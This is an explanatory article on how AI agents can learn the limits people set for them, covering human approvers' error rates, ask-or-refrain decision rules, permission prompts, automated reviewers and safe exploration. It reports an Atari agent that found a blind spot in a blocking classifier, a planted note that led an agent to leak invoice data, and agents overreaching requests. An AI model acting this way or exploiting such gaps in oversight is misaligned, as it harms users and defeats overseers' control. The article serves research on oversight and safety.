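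The link between people's hypothetical answers and their later choices was weakest in the case closest to a prohibition. Some people had pulled the lever in the old test when doing so saved nobody. They were only five points more likely than others to pull it when that destroyed more bonuses than it saved, and the difference could be chance. A dollar is also a small stake. Still, if a modest link holds after more than four years and a change of stakes, hypothetical answers reflect more than a person's mood at the time.

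### Why people overstate what they would pay

Economists have studied the gap between imagined and real choices for much longer, because governments use surveys to put a price on things nobody sells, such as a clean river. Economists call this gap *hypothetical bias*. If people say they would pay $27 for something and actually pay $20, the ratio of imagined to real value is 1.35.

That is also the median ratio that Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) found across 28 studies in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*. Another review put the average at 3.2. In *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) found an overstatement of just 21%, which is a ratio of 1.21.

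Much of the disagreement comes from a few extreme results. If five studies found ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.6 and 10.85, their median would be 1.35 but their average would be 3.2, even though four of them found ratios of 1.6 or less. Schmidt and Bijmolt averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which reduces the influence of extreme values. In this example, that would give a typical ratio of about 1.9.

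The reviews also covered different goods. Schmidt and Bijmolt looked at consumer products, which people have often bought before. Murphy and colleagues found weak evidence that the bias is larger for public goods, such as wetlands, which few people have ever paid for. An agent should expect a similar pattern with prohibitions. A nurse has often seen trolleys pass beds, but she may never have seen a robot restrain a patient, so her answer about the restraint deserves less trust.

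Economists have tried several corrections:

- **Certainty questions.** After somebody says yes, the interviewer asks how sure they are, for instance on a scale from 1 to 10, and counts only confident answers as a yes. This often brings imagined choices close to real ones. The right cut-off varies between studies, however, and researchers can find it only by comparing answers with real purchases.
- **Reminders.** Before the question, the interviewer explains that people tend to overstate what they would pay and asks them to answer as if they had to pay now. The results are mixed. In an experiment with sports cards, this worked with ordinary collectors but not with experienced dealers. In a field experiment with a programme for managing diabetes, it failed where a certainty question succeeded.
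- **Real consequences.** The interviewer arranges for the answer to matter, for example by carrying out one choice picked at random, as Dickinson did. When that isn't possible, it can help if people believe that the survey will influence a decision.

### From prices to prohibitions

What a person actually pays is a natural standard for checking the price they stated, but a prohibition has no such standard, for the reasons that the shocks for money illustrate. Dividing a stated price by 1.35 also gives a better guess at the real price, whereas a yes-or-no verdict can't be corrected with a ratio.

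The direction of the error is also harder to predict for prohibitions than for prices. People in surveys overstate what they would pay because they don't have to pay it. People can easily forbid something they never have to do without, and forbidding it may make them look principled. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that a wish to look good may partly explain why students were more reluctant to harm imaginary mice than real ones. This would lead to false prohibitions. But a manager who can easily picture the time she would save, and has only a vague idea of the harm, may give a false permission instead.

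The corrections used in surveys carry over to an agent's questions better than the numbers do. Making answers count is easy because an agent's questions have real consequences. The assistant can tell its manager, "From Monday I will follow whatever you say here", while few interviewers in a survey about a wetland could honestly say the same. It can also describe what she would have to do if she says no, such as approve 20 emails a day, and what might go wrong if she says yes.

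Asking people how certain they are suits prohibitions particularly well because the agent can treat an unsure yes as a no and leave every no unchanged. This can only reduce false permissions, though it also increases false prohibitions. Economists have to choose the certainty cut-off so that answers match what people buy, but for a prohibition, designers can choose it according to how harmful a false permission would be.

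Reminding people that others usually answer too leniently is riskier. It may only make them answer too strictly, and the designers would need to know that the claim was true of the prohibition in question. It is safer to ask people to picture the case in detail, or to show it to them in a clip.

### The same question on another day

If someone answers the same question differently from one week to the next, at least one of the answers is wrong, unless something relevant has changed. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They asked the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, varying only the order. In controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average. Changes were more common when people found a decision difficult or took longer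 over it.

A slow answer is a useful warning sign, because an agent can time answers without asking extra questions. If the manager replies at once about five emails and hesitates over the sixth, the agent should ask about the sixth again. The finding also fits the earlier calculations about noise near a boundary.

Over longer periods, the average answer may hardly move. Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman (2018), in *Is utilitarian sacrifice becoming more morally permissible?*, had a panel judge several dilemmas again after eight years and found no overall change. Individuals may still have changed their answers, since equal numbers could have moved in opposite directions. The researchers also found that younger generations accepted sacrificing one person to save several more readily than earlier generations had at the same age. A boundary that an agent learned from one group of staff may therefore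 be out of date for their successors, even if nobody has changed their mind.

The way a question is asked can change a person's answer within minutes. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) tested *procedure invariance*, the principle that two ways of asking about a preference should reveal the same preference. It found violations in sacrificial dilemmas and concluded that people at least sometimes construct a moral judgment on the spot, depending on the context and the task. If so, the person may have no settled boundary for the agent to uncover, and the agent's questions would help create one.

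Repeating a question in the same words can reduce noise in the answers, but the result might still depend on those words. The agent therefore has to vary the wording. The assistant could ask the manager whether it may tell a client that a report will be late, and on another day ask whether it should check with her before doing so. If she says yes to both, she has allowed the message and also asked to approve it first. The assistant should then show her both answers and let her decide, which also gives her a chance to reflect. Until then, it should treat the case as undecided.

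### Measure the two kinds of error separately

A single figure for accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a nurse judges 100 cases, of which 90 are permitted and 10 are prohibited. If she permits all of them, she is 90% accurate and has missed every prohibition. Designers therefore need two rates:

- false permission rate = prohibited cases that the person permits / all prohibited cases
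- false prohibition rate = permitted cases that the person forbids / all permitted cases

In this example the first rate is 100% and the second is zero.

**Cases with known verdicts.** The most direct way to estimate the rates is to mix in cases that already have a settled verdict, without telling the person which they are. The verdicts might come from written hospital rules or from a review panel's findings on past incidents. They might also be the person's own earlier judgments of real events, with names and details changed, to test whether her answers match what she thought when she saw the events happen.

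Suppose the nurse permits 6 of 30 prohibited cases and forbids 3 of 30 permitted ones. Her estimated error rates are 20% and 10%. With so few cases the estimates are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from about 8% to 39%. Even if she makes no mistakes on 30 prohibited cases, her true error rate on such cases could still be nearly 10%. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%, she would have to judge 299 prohibited cases without error, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

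Settled cases also tend to be clear. People will probably make more mistakes on the borderline cases that an agent most wants to ask about, so the test overstates their accuracy unless it includes some difficult cases that a panel has resolved.

The same test can show whether it is worth asking people how certain they are. Suppose the nurse was sure of only 2 of her 6 false permissions, and of 21 of the 27 cases she correctly permitted. If the robot counts an unsure yes as a no, the false permission rate falls from 20% to 7%, but the false prohibition rate rises from 10% to 30%.

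**Repeated cases.** When there are no known verdicts, designers can ask about the same case twice, some days apart. If each answer is wrong with probability *e*, and the errors are independent, the two answers will disagree with probability

2*e*(1 − *e*).

If 32% of repeated answers disagree, the error rate *e* is 20%, assuming that people are right more often than not. This rate combines false permissions and false prohibitions. To separate them, designers can ask each question several times and provisionally treat the majority answer as correct. A stray yes among several noes is then probably a false permission, and a stray no among several yeses is probably a false prohibition. Repeating questions does not reveal mistakes that a person makes every time.

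Asking several people about the same cases can expose some of these consistent mistakes. With enough cases, designers can even estimate both error rates for each person without knowing any correct verdicts. They do this by searching for the error rates that best explain the pattern of agreement, a method that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979.

The method needs answers from at least three people, because two people's answers provide fewer figures than there are unknowns. Each person has two unknown error rates, and the share of cases that are really prohibited is also unknown. Two people therefore make five unknowns, but their answers can form only four patterns (yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes and no–no). Since the frequencies of these patterns must add up to 100%, they provide only three independent figures. Three people make seven unknowns, and their eight possible patterns provide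 seven independent figures, which is just enough. The method also has to assume that people are right more often than wrong, because otherwise swapping "permitted" and "prohibited" would explain the answers equally well.

Once the rates are known, designers can choose how to combine the answers. Suppose three nurses each have a false permission rate of 20% and a false prohibition rate of 10%, and make their mistakes independently:

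| The robot may act if | False permission rate | False prohibition rate |
|---|---|---|
| one particular nurse says yes | 20% | 10% |
| at least two of the three say yes | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| all three say yes | 0.8% | 27.1% |

Taking the majority answer reduces both kinds of error. Requiring all three to agree nearly eliminates false permissions but wrongly forbids more than a quarter of what is permitted. Which rule is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

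These figures depend heavily on the nurses making their mistakes independently. If a misleading description fools all three nurses in 10% of the prohibited cases, the last rule can't bring the false permission rate below 10%. The Dawid–Skene method wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it counts a unanimous yes as strong evidence that a case is permitted. Only known verdicts or real outcomes can expose an error that all the nurses share. Showing them the case in different forms, such as a clip for one and a written description for another, makes the same flaw less likely to mislead all of them.

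People may also disagree because they draw the line in different places. In the racing-game study by Kazantzidis and colleagues, one person was more lenient than the other about a car that was almost on the grass, and neither had made a mistake. If the nurses hold different views about how close is too close, averaging their answers may produce a boundary that none of them would draw. Repeating cases helps to distinguish such differences from errors, because a nurse who makes random errors will contradict herself, whereas a nurse with a different boundary will contradict only the others.

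Finally, the two rates don't directly say how many of the robot's permissions are false. That also depends on how many of the cases it asks about are prohibited. With one nurse whose rates are 20% and 10%:

| Share of cases that are prohibited | Share of yes answers that are false permissions |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.72) = 5% |
| 50% | 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45) = 18% |

An agent that chooses questions for information gain will ask mostly about cases that could go either way, so its situation is closer to the second row. The nurse is as reliable there as in the first row, but each yes she gives is more than three times as likely to be wrong.

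## Decide whether to ask, try or refrain

Once designers have estimated how often a person wrongly permits or forbids an act, they can work out whether the agent should ask that person, act without asking, or refrain. Asking can be worse than refraining, because the agent will act on a mistaken yes.

### The rule and an example

Let *p* be the probability that an act is prohibited, *G* the gain from doing it if it is permitted, *L* the loss from doing it if it is prohibited, and *c* the cost of asking. The person has a false permission rate *a* and a false prohibition rate *b*, and the agent does what the person says. The expected values are:

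- trying: (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*
- refraining: 0
- asking: (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*G* − *paL* − *c*

An agent that asks gets the gain only if the act is permitted and the person says so. It suffers the loss only if the act is prohibited and the person wrongly allows it.

Suppose the hospital robot can save 10 minutes by driving through a treatment room, but there is a 2% chance that the room is sterile and off limits. Contaminating it would be as bad for the staff as losing 10,000 minutes. Asking a nurse takes one minute.

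| Option | Calculation | Value in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Drive through without asking | 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 10,000 | −190.2 |
| Go round the room | – | 0 |
| Ask a nurse who is always right | 0.98 × 10 − 1 | 8.8 |
| Ask a nurse with *a* = 5% and *b* = 10% | 0.98 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.02 × 0.05 × 10,000 − 1 | −2.18 |

The robot should ask the perfect nurse, but with the fallible one it does better to go round. If *b* stays at 10%, asking beats going round only when *a* is below

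(0.98 × 0.9 × 10 − 1) / (0.02 × 10,000) = 3.9%.

Even if the question took no time, this limit would rise only to 4.4%, so quicker questions hardly help. Reducing false permissions helps much more, even if this adds many false prohibitions. If the robot counted an unsure yes as a no, and this halved *a* to 2.5% but tripled *b* to 30%, asking would be worth 0.86 minutes.

Asking several people can help too. Asking a single nurse with a false permission rate of 20% and a false prohibition rate of 10% is worth −32.2 minutes. If the robot asks three such nurses and needs a yes from all of them, asking is worth 2.5 minutes, even though it takes three times as much time. But if a misleading description led all three to say yes in 10% of prohibited cases, the average loss would be at least 20 minutes, and the robot should go round.

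The answer to a hypothetical query may also cover many later trips. The robot asks only once, but the gain and the risk recur on every trip. With *a* at 3%, the robot gains an average of 2.82 minutes per trip, so one question that covers 100 trips brings a net gain of about 281 minutes. With *a* at 5%, it loses an average of 1.18 minutes per trip, so reusing the answer adds to the loss.

The size of the possible loss also changes the best choice. With the fallible nurse from the table and a 2% chance of a prohibition:

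| Loss | Try | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.8 | 7.77 | try |
| 1,000 | −10.2 | 6.82 | ask |
| 10,000 | −190.2 | −2.18 | refrain |

Trying is best for losses below about 104 minutes, and refraining is best above 7,820.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule needs a fairly precise value of *p*. With a loss of 10,000 minutes and the fallible nurse, trying is best if *p* is below about 0.02%, refraining is best if it is above about 1.6%, and asking is best in between. With a nurse who never errs, asking is best from 0.01% to 90%. Designers can rarely estimate *p* precisely enough to tell whether it falls in the narrower range. An agent is most likely to set *p* too low when it has overlooked a danger, such as the cat that escapes through an open door. Designers can calculate with the highest and lowest plausible values of *p* to see whether the choice changes.

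Averaging over possibilities can also hide a risk, as Moldovan and Abbeel showed with a small counterexample. In a similar case, a robot doesn't know whether a door opens from the inside, and it is equally likely that the door always does or never does. If the robot's software replaces these two possibilities with one door that opens on half of all attempts, it will predict that the robot can get out after a few tries, when the robot actually has a 50% chance of being trapped for good.

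The rule treats a prohibition as a penalty that enough saved time can outweigh, which makes no sense for some losses. If the shortcut saved 13 minutes instead of 10, asking the fallible nurse would become worthwhile, although the danger would be no smaller. For a real prohibition, designers can instead set a maximum acceptable risk. If this nurse says yes, the chance that the room is off limits is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.882), or about 0.11%. If the maximum is 0.01%, the robot must go round, however much time the shortcut would save.

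A limit on the risk of each act doesn't limit the total risk. If each of 10,000 acts has an independent 0.01% chance of being prohibited, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is.

Acts that are harmless individually can also combine into a prohibited result. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in the files leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a report, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this last step has no reason to refuse.

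In the study, 80 volunteers judged such requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. When shown a short description of the next step, they approved 55.0% of the prohibited requests. They approved 32.5% when shown a full log of earlier steps, and 24.2% when shown a summary of what those steps added up to. The difference between the log and the summary could be due to chance. The summary also made people slightly stricter with harmless requests. They approved 85.8% of these with the summary, compared with 91.7% with the short description.

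The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description, 33 with the summary and 39 with the log, because reviewers had more to read. The better-informed reviewers would still be worth asking when the possible loss is serious. If the slower review takes twice as much time and the other figures from the treatment-room example stay the same, asking would beat refraining for losses up to about 1,330 minutes with the summary, but only up to about 730 with the short description.

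### A person who blocks every dangerous act

A person can also watch the agent and stop it just before it does something prohibited, instead of answering questions. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Trial without Error* with agents learning to play Atari games. Whenever the agent chose a prohibited action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about four hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking for the rest of training.

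The researchers invented a prohibition for each game. In Pong, the paddle could not go near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders the agent could not shoot its own barriers. With blocking, agents learned both games without violating the prohibitions, while agents without oversight committed more than 10,000 violations in each. Agents that were penalized for prohibited actions but could still carry them out never completely stopped taking them. In Pong, they gradually forgot to avoid the prohibited area as they continued learning, so the classifier had to stay active.

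The third game, Road Runner, was harder. The agent was not allowed to lose a life on the first level, but it could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of that level. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could wait to be killed in the top corner of the screen, where the classifier didn't recognize the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the classifier. Deaths then fell to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight, but never to zero.

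Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour with a simple formula:

time = seconds per observation × observations per prohibited action × prohibited actions needed.

For Pong, the person needed 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, to collect 120 examples of prohibited actions, because the new agent tried them often. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, it tried one only about every 100,000 observations, and at that rate collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. In a larger game, Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from, and a person would need at least a year to watch it.

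Someone watching a careful agent learns less per hour because prohibited cases come up less often. With hypothetical queries, the system can construct these cases instead of waiting for them. At 0.8 seconds each, a person could judge 120 prohibited and 120 permitted Pong positions in just over three minutes. But realistic cases can take many hours of human work to construct, as in Rahtz and colleagues' 3D experiment, which used 160 person-hours of exploration.

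Live blocking also works only if events are slow enough for a person to step in and if blocking the last action before the harm can still prevent it. Saunders and colleagues slowed the games down and chose prohibitions for which blocking the last action was enough. In ordinary Pong, the mistake that loses a point may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost. People can take their time over a hypothetical case, and the case can start with the early mistake.

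### Permission requests and tired reviewers

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly all of its permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93%, slightly below the later figure of 97%. To test how well people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it had no effect.)

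Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command, so the overall false permission rate was 86.4%, far above the 3.9% limit for the robot's nurse. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, and people with something to lose might be more careful.

Many users avoid permission requests. Nearly half of the users of Claude Code's command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and the rule is usually broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off.

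*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command that runs a script but not what the script does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. An agent that treated every approval as evidence of what is allowed could therefore wrongly learn that many forbidden actions are permitted.

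The rule treats the burden of asking as fixed, but each request may also make people less careful with later ones. If a person's false permission rate rises from 83% to 95% over a long session, as the testers' did, each later question in the treatment-room example leads to an average additional loss of 24 minutes (0.02 × 0.12 × 10,000), far more than the minute it takes to answer. Designers should save questions for cases where the answer matters, even if each one seems quick to answer.

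### What replaced some of the requests

One alternative is to restrict what the agent can do. InfoQ (2025) described how Anthropic introduced a *sandbox*, which sets fixed limits on the folders and network addresses the agent can reach. The agent can work inside it with far fewer requests for permission. Anthropic has since put most of its engineering effort into this kind of containment, because any reviewer that relies on judgment will sometimes miss something.

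Another option is to have a second AI model review the actions that leave the sandbox, as OpenAI did for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions, 720 of which needed to leave the sandbox. Without the reviewer, each of the 720 would have interrupted the user, taking more than three hours in total at 16 seconds per decision. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

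Automated reviewers make both kinds of mistake:

| Reviewer | False permissions | False prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, one dangerous command each | 86.4% | not measured |
| Claude Code's reviewer, same commands | 11% | not measured |
| Claude Code's reviewer, earlier test on real actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Codex's reviewer, invented dangerous actions and real approved ones | 9.7% | 0.9% |

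The first two rows are directly comparable, but the others come from different tests. The 17% figure is rough because it is based on only 52 dangerous actions. None of these reviewers would be accurate enough for the treatment room. But probably far fewer than 2% of coding actions are prohibited. With the same gain and loss, and if asking has no downside, asking a reviewer with error rates of 17% and 0.4% is better than refraining when fewer than about 0.6% of actions are prohibited.

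The same reviewer starts with a fast filter, which wrongly allows 6.6% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower check then looks again at everything the filter blocked. This reduces the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked to 0.4%, but raises the share of dangerous actions wrongly allowed to 17%. If allowing a harmless action gains 10 and allowing a dangerous one loses 10,000, the filter alone would be the better choice if more than about one action in 1,300 were dangerous.

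Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. A hypothetical question, such as whether cleaning up may include overwriting history, could settle this in advance.

Some evidence also comes from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that their testers found ways to mislead the automated reviewer.

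People can also set rules before the agent starts, which comes closest to answering a hypothetical query. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, and another relied on automated review. The third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

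Setting rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but it didn't reliably save time overall. It also blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 when the agent asked.

"Ask" was a reasonable answer to such broad questions, since whether an agent may delete something depends on the item. Participants might have given firmer answers about specific cases, such as a thumbnail image in a downloads folder. They judged two examples in each category, but the rules they then wrote covered the whole category.

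### Test outward from what is known to be safe

An agent can sometimes find a boundary by itself without crossing it, by starting from a case known to be safe and moving outward in small steps. A novice helicopter pilot, for example, lifts off slightly and lands again many times before flying higher.

SafeOpt, an algorithm from Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turns this into a calculation. The agent needs at least one safe case to start from, a measurable score with a known safety threshold, and a limit on how quickly the score can change between similar cases. It may test a new case only if

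lowest plausible score of a tested case − maximum change per unit of distance × distance ≥ threshold.

Suppose patients rate their comfort from 0 to 10 as the hospital robot passes, a score of at least 5 is acceptable, and the score falls by at most 0.1 for each centimetre closer the robot gets. If the robot is confident that the score at 100 cm is at least 8, the score at 70 cm must be at least 5, so it may try passing at 70 cm. If it then finds a score of at least 6.5 there, it may try 55 cm. Repeated measurements reduce the uncertainty and can allow the robot to pass even closer.

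Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every case SafeOpt tests is safe and it finds nearly the best case it can safely reach. They tried it on data from rats with spinal cord injuries, aiming to find electrical stimulation that produced strong muscle responses while avoiding settings that worked badly and were often painful. SafeOpt explored a large part of the safe settings and very rarely chose an unsafe one, while a standard optimization method soon chose unsafe settings.

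The guarantee fails if the score can drop more suddenly than the designers assumed. For example, a patient's drip line might hang 60 cm from the bed, and nobody could infer that from the comfort scores at 70 cm. SafeOpt can also get stuck on one side of a prohibited region, like the cautious method that Lindner and colleagues tried.

For agents that move around, a safe step must leave a way back. Moldovan and Abbeel tested their method in a simulation based on elevation data from Mars, with a vehicle that could drive down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. With ordinary exploration, the vehicle soon got stuck in a crater. A vehicle that kept at least a 98% chance of being able to return learned more than twice as much about the terrain, and one that accepted 70% learned about 11 times as much. Some caution helped because getting stuck ended the exploration, but too much kept the vehicle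 from seeing most of the area.

More recent methods can start from a cautious policy learned in a simulator or from old data. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), the agent keeps a running total of the harm so far. Before each action, it adds a pessimistic forecast of the harm that would follow if it took the action and then returned to the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the agreed limit, the cautious policy takes over at once.

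In a test of this method, a real remote-controlled car had to reach a goal behind three tires. The car stayed within its limit throughout five training runs and ended up earning about twice as much reward as the cautious policy. The method limits the expected total harm, which is weaker than forbidding every violation. It also assumes that the starting policy is safe and that someone can reset the car between attempts.

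A simulator lets the agent make its worst mistakes where they do no damage, but the simulator has to be accurate. Saunders and colleagues point out that nobody can accurately simulate people for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

None of these methods finds out what people consider acceptable. Somebody must tell SafeOpt that a comfort score of 5 is enough, or tell the car that hitting a tire counts as harm. A few hypothetical queries could supply the threshold and the first safe case, and the agent could then measure the rest.

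### When a trial is better than a question

If the harm is small or easy to undo, it is often better to try than to ask. When the loss was 50 minutes, the robot did better by driving through the room than by asking the fallible nurse. Likewise, an agent can put the thumbnail image in the Trash without asking. Claude Code's automated reviewer doesn't check edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them in the project's version history.

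The agent has to be right that the act is reversible. Anthropic warns that an agent may mistake a shared resource for a test copy. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether an action can be undone, which would help people decide which requests deserve their attention. Some acts only look reversible. An agent can delete a file it has shared but can't make the recipient forget what was in it. The harm may also appear too late, for example if the cat escapes an hour after the robot has left.

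A trial can also be better when nobody knows the answer. If the nurse is equally likely to say yes whether or not the act is prohibited, her answer carries no information. The value of asking is then the value of trying, multiplied by the chance that she says yes, minus the time it takes to ask. In the original treatment-room example, if she says yes half the time, this is 0.5 × (−190.2) − 1 = −96.1 minutes. Such a question is always worse than the better of trying and refraining.

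In spinal stimulation, for example, even experts can't tell beforehand how a new setting will affect a particular patient. But they can say which reactions would be unacceptable, and the agent can then test new settings, starting near one the patient already tolerates. If there is no such setting and a single bad trial could kill the patient, the agent should refrain.

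## Act on the answers and check that the boundary was learned

Once an agent has its answers, it may act on them thousands of times, and small risks add up. If each step carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the agent has only a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting through 1,000 steps without one:

| Chance of catastrophe per step | Chance of surviving 1,000 steps | Chance of surviving 10,000 steps |
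|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99% | 90% |

A low average error is therefore not enough. Suppose an agent's risk of a fatal error is 1/2 on its first step, 1/3 on its second, 1/4 on its third and so on. Its average risk over 1,000 steps is only about 0.65% and still falling, but its chance of surviving them all is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 1,000/1,001 = 1/1,001. If the risk fell faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the agent would have a 1/2 chance of surviving forever.

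### Ask when the situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether as the objective, whereas most learning theory aims for a low average error. This chance is the product of the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. At every step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the steps minus the agent's own, so the mentor doesn't have to be perfect.

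The researchers want this total regret to approach zero as the planned number of steps grows. They also want the agent to ask on a smaller and smaller share of steps. The agent never observes how risky its actions were, only what the mentor does when asked. (A robot that squeezes past a drip stand without touching it can't tell whether the move was safe or lucky.)

The agent can apply an answer elsewhere because of an assumption called *local generalization*. Let *m*(*x*) be the mentor's action in situation *x*, and let *μ*(*x*, *a*) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action *a* there. For any two situations *x* and *x*′,

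|*μ*(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − *μ*(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × distance between *x* and *x*′.

Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. Suppose a nurse has shown the hospital robot how to get past a bed with 90 cm of room, and the robot now has 88 cm. If *L* is 0.01 percentage points per centimetre, copying her adds at most 0.02 percentage points to the risk.

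Like SafeOpt's guarantee, this one fails if the danger rises sharply between similar cases. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, discuss a spot on an X-ray that is much more likely to be cancer if it is larger than 3 mm. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would look similar but need different treatment. A better measure of similarity would place them far apart, as they point out, but whoever builds it has to know that the risk jumps at 3 mm.

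### Asking too rarely leads to catastrophe

Local generalization is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks its mentor on an ever smaller share of steps, its worst-case chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100% as the number of steps grows, even if the mentor would never cause one.

The proof represents each situation as a number between 0 and 1 and divides this range into *N* short sections, where *N* is large. In each section, one of two actions is right, and an answer about one section provides no information about the others. Both actions are safe at the edges of a section. The wrong action is most dangerous in the middle, where it adds *L*/(2*N*) to the risk.

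With *L* = 1 and 10,000 sections, a wrong action adds at most 0.005 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and 0.0025 on average. Suppose the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 90% of the sections then contain no question, and the agent can only guess there, so it chooses wrongly on about 450,000 steps. The added risks sum to 11.25, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^−11.25, or 1 in 77,000.

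### A mentor whose behaviour the agent can learn

The agent can do much better if the mentor follows a pattern that is simple enough to learn. It has to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the theorem measures how complicated this class is in one of two ways:

- *VC dimension* is the largest number of cases for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers.
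- *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on even the best learner by choosing the cases one at a time.

Suppose the mentor drives through a gap only if it is wider than some fixed width, which the robot doesn't know. The class of such rules has VC dimension 1, because any single gap is permitted by some rules and forbidden by others, but no rule permits a narrow gap and forbids a wider one. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can always pick a new gap between the widest one known to be forbidden and the narrowest one known to be permitted.

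The theorem applies if the Littlestone dimension is finite. It also applies if the VC dimension is finite and situations arise randomly, with no narrow range of them too likely. The gap rule satisfies only the second condition. A robot that encounters gaps of all widths in ordinary corridors can learn the rule, but the theorem gives no guarantee if someone keeps arranging the beds to be as confusing as possible.

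The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent gives each candidate policy a weight. On randomly chosen steps it asks the mentor, then lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. On the other steps, it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights and checks which action that policy proposes.
3. If the mentor has already chosen this action in a similar enough situation, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks.

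The weights limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the similarity check limits how much risk each departure adds. For situations that a single number can describe, and leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the bounds work out like this:

| Planned steps | Wrong actions | Most risk that each can add | Most total added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 0.0001 × *L* | 0.01 × *L* |
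| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.000001 × *L* | 0.001 × *L* |

The longer-running agent makes more mistakes but takes less risk in total, because it uses a stricter standard of similarity from the start. An agent doesn't become safer just by running past its planned number of steps.

### When actions cannot be undone

The 2024 theorem is only about avoiding catastrophe. The 2025 paper adds a task with a reward at every step, in an environment where each action can have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent.

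It runs the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting point and compares their total rewards. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent that enters Hell while its mentor enters Heaven loses a point on almost every step from then on. This agent would have counted as successful under some earlier theories, which compared it only with what anyone could still achieve from where it ended up.

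Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average loss per step and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero. They assume that copying the mentor's action from a similar state has similar consequences, and they keep the earlier conditions on the mentor's policies. Under these assumptions, an agent that closely matches the mentor's safety is unlikely to stray from the mentor's path, so it loses little reward on average. If the total added risk is 0.01 over 10,000 steps and each step is worth at most one point, the agent loses at most about 100 points on average.

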